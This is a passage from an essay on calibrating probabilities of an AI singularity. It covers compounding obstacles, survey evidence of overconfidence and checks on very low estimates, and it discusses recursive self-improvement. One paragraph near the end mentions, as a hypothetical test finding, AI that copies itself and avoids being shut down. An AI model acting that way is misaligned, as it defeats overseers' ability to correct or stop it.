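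People who are confident that a singularity will happen can be overconfident too, because it also depends on several things going a certain way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments impose a lasting ban on AI that improves AI, a 10% chance that a war or disaster wrecks the industry for the rest of the century, and a 10% chance that research hits an obstacle nobody can get past. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 73%, so nobody who accepts these numbers can be 99% sure of a singularity by 2100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he doesn't claim to be certain. He allows that someone could stop the companies, that the estimates could be wrong, or that bottlenecks could appear.

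Alexander found near-certainty on both sides of a question in a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website Less Wrong. About 80 were at least 99.9% certain that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that there aren't. Nobody knows which group is right, but one of them must be wrong. So at least 80 of these 250 people, or 32%, were wrong when they had put the chance of that at 0.1% or less, even though most of them had presumably read a good deal about overconfidence.

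It takes less evidence to justify giving a singularity a probability of 1% than 99%, because a singularity is an unusual event, and unusual events should start with a lower probability than the continuation of ordinary life. This supports moderate scepticism, but it doesn't justify going from 1% to one in a million, which is lower by a further factor of 10,000.

### Checks on a low number

Whether a tiny probability for a singularity is overconfident depends on what event the person has in mind and by when. One in a million may be reasonable for a singularity within the next week, or for one that unfolds in a particular way. The 2015 commenter explicitly meant any human-level AI within the century.

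The next step is to find out where the number came from. Someone with good grounds for it can point to a count, a long record or a calculation, and explain why it applies to this case. People who lack such grounds usually say that the idea is absurd or sounds like science fiction. That may be a reason to think it unlikely, but it isn't enough to decide between one in a thousand and one in a million. Asking for the same probability in a different format can show whether the number is stable enough to rely on.

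A sceptic whose probability estimate rests on an argument should also say how likely a singularity would be if that argument were wrong. Someone who defends an estimate of one in a million by appealing to diminishing returns needs either extraordinary confidence in that argument or a separate reason to think a singularity unlikely even if the argument is wrong. Several independent obstacles could provide such a reason, but Thorstad's aren't clearly independent, since an AI much better than people at research might find ways around more than one of them.

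It also helps to ask which observations would change the sceptic's mind, and how likely they are. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they would take the danger more seriously if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Someone who can't think of anything that would raise their estimate to 1% either has an exceptionally strong proof or isn't really estimating the probability.

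The last check is to compare the person's other expectations with what has happened since. Anyone who gave human-level AI one chance in a million in 2015 must have had some idea of what computers would and wouldn't be doing by now. If they also thought computers wouldn't write software or prove famous theorems this century, then with 74 years of it left, they have already been badly wrong about the abilities closest to the one they dismissed.
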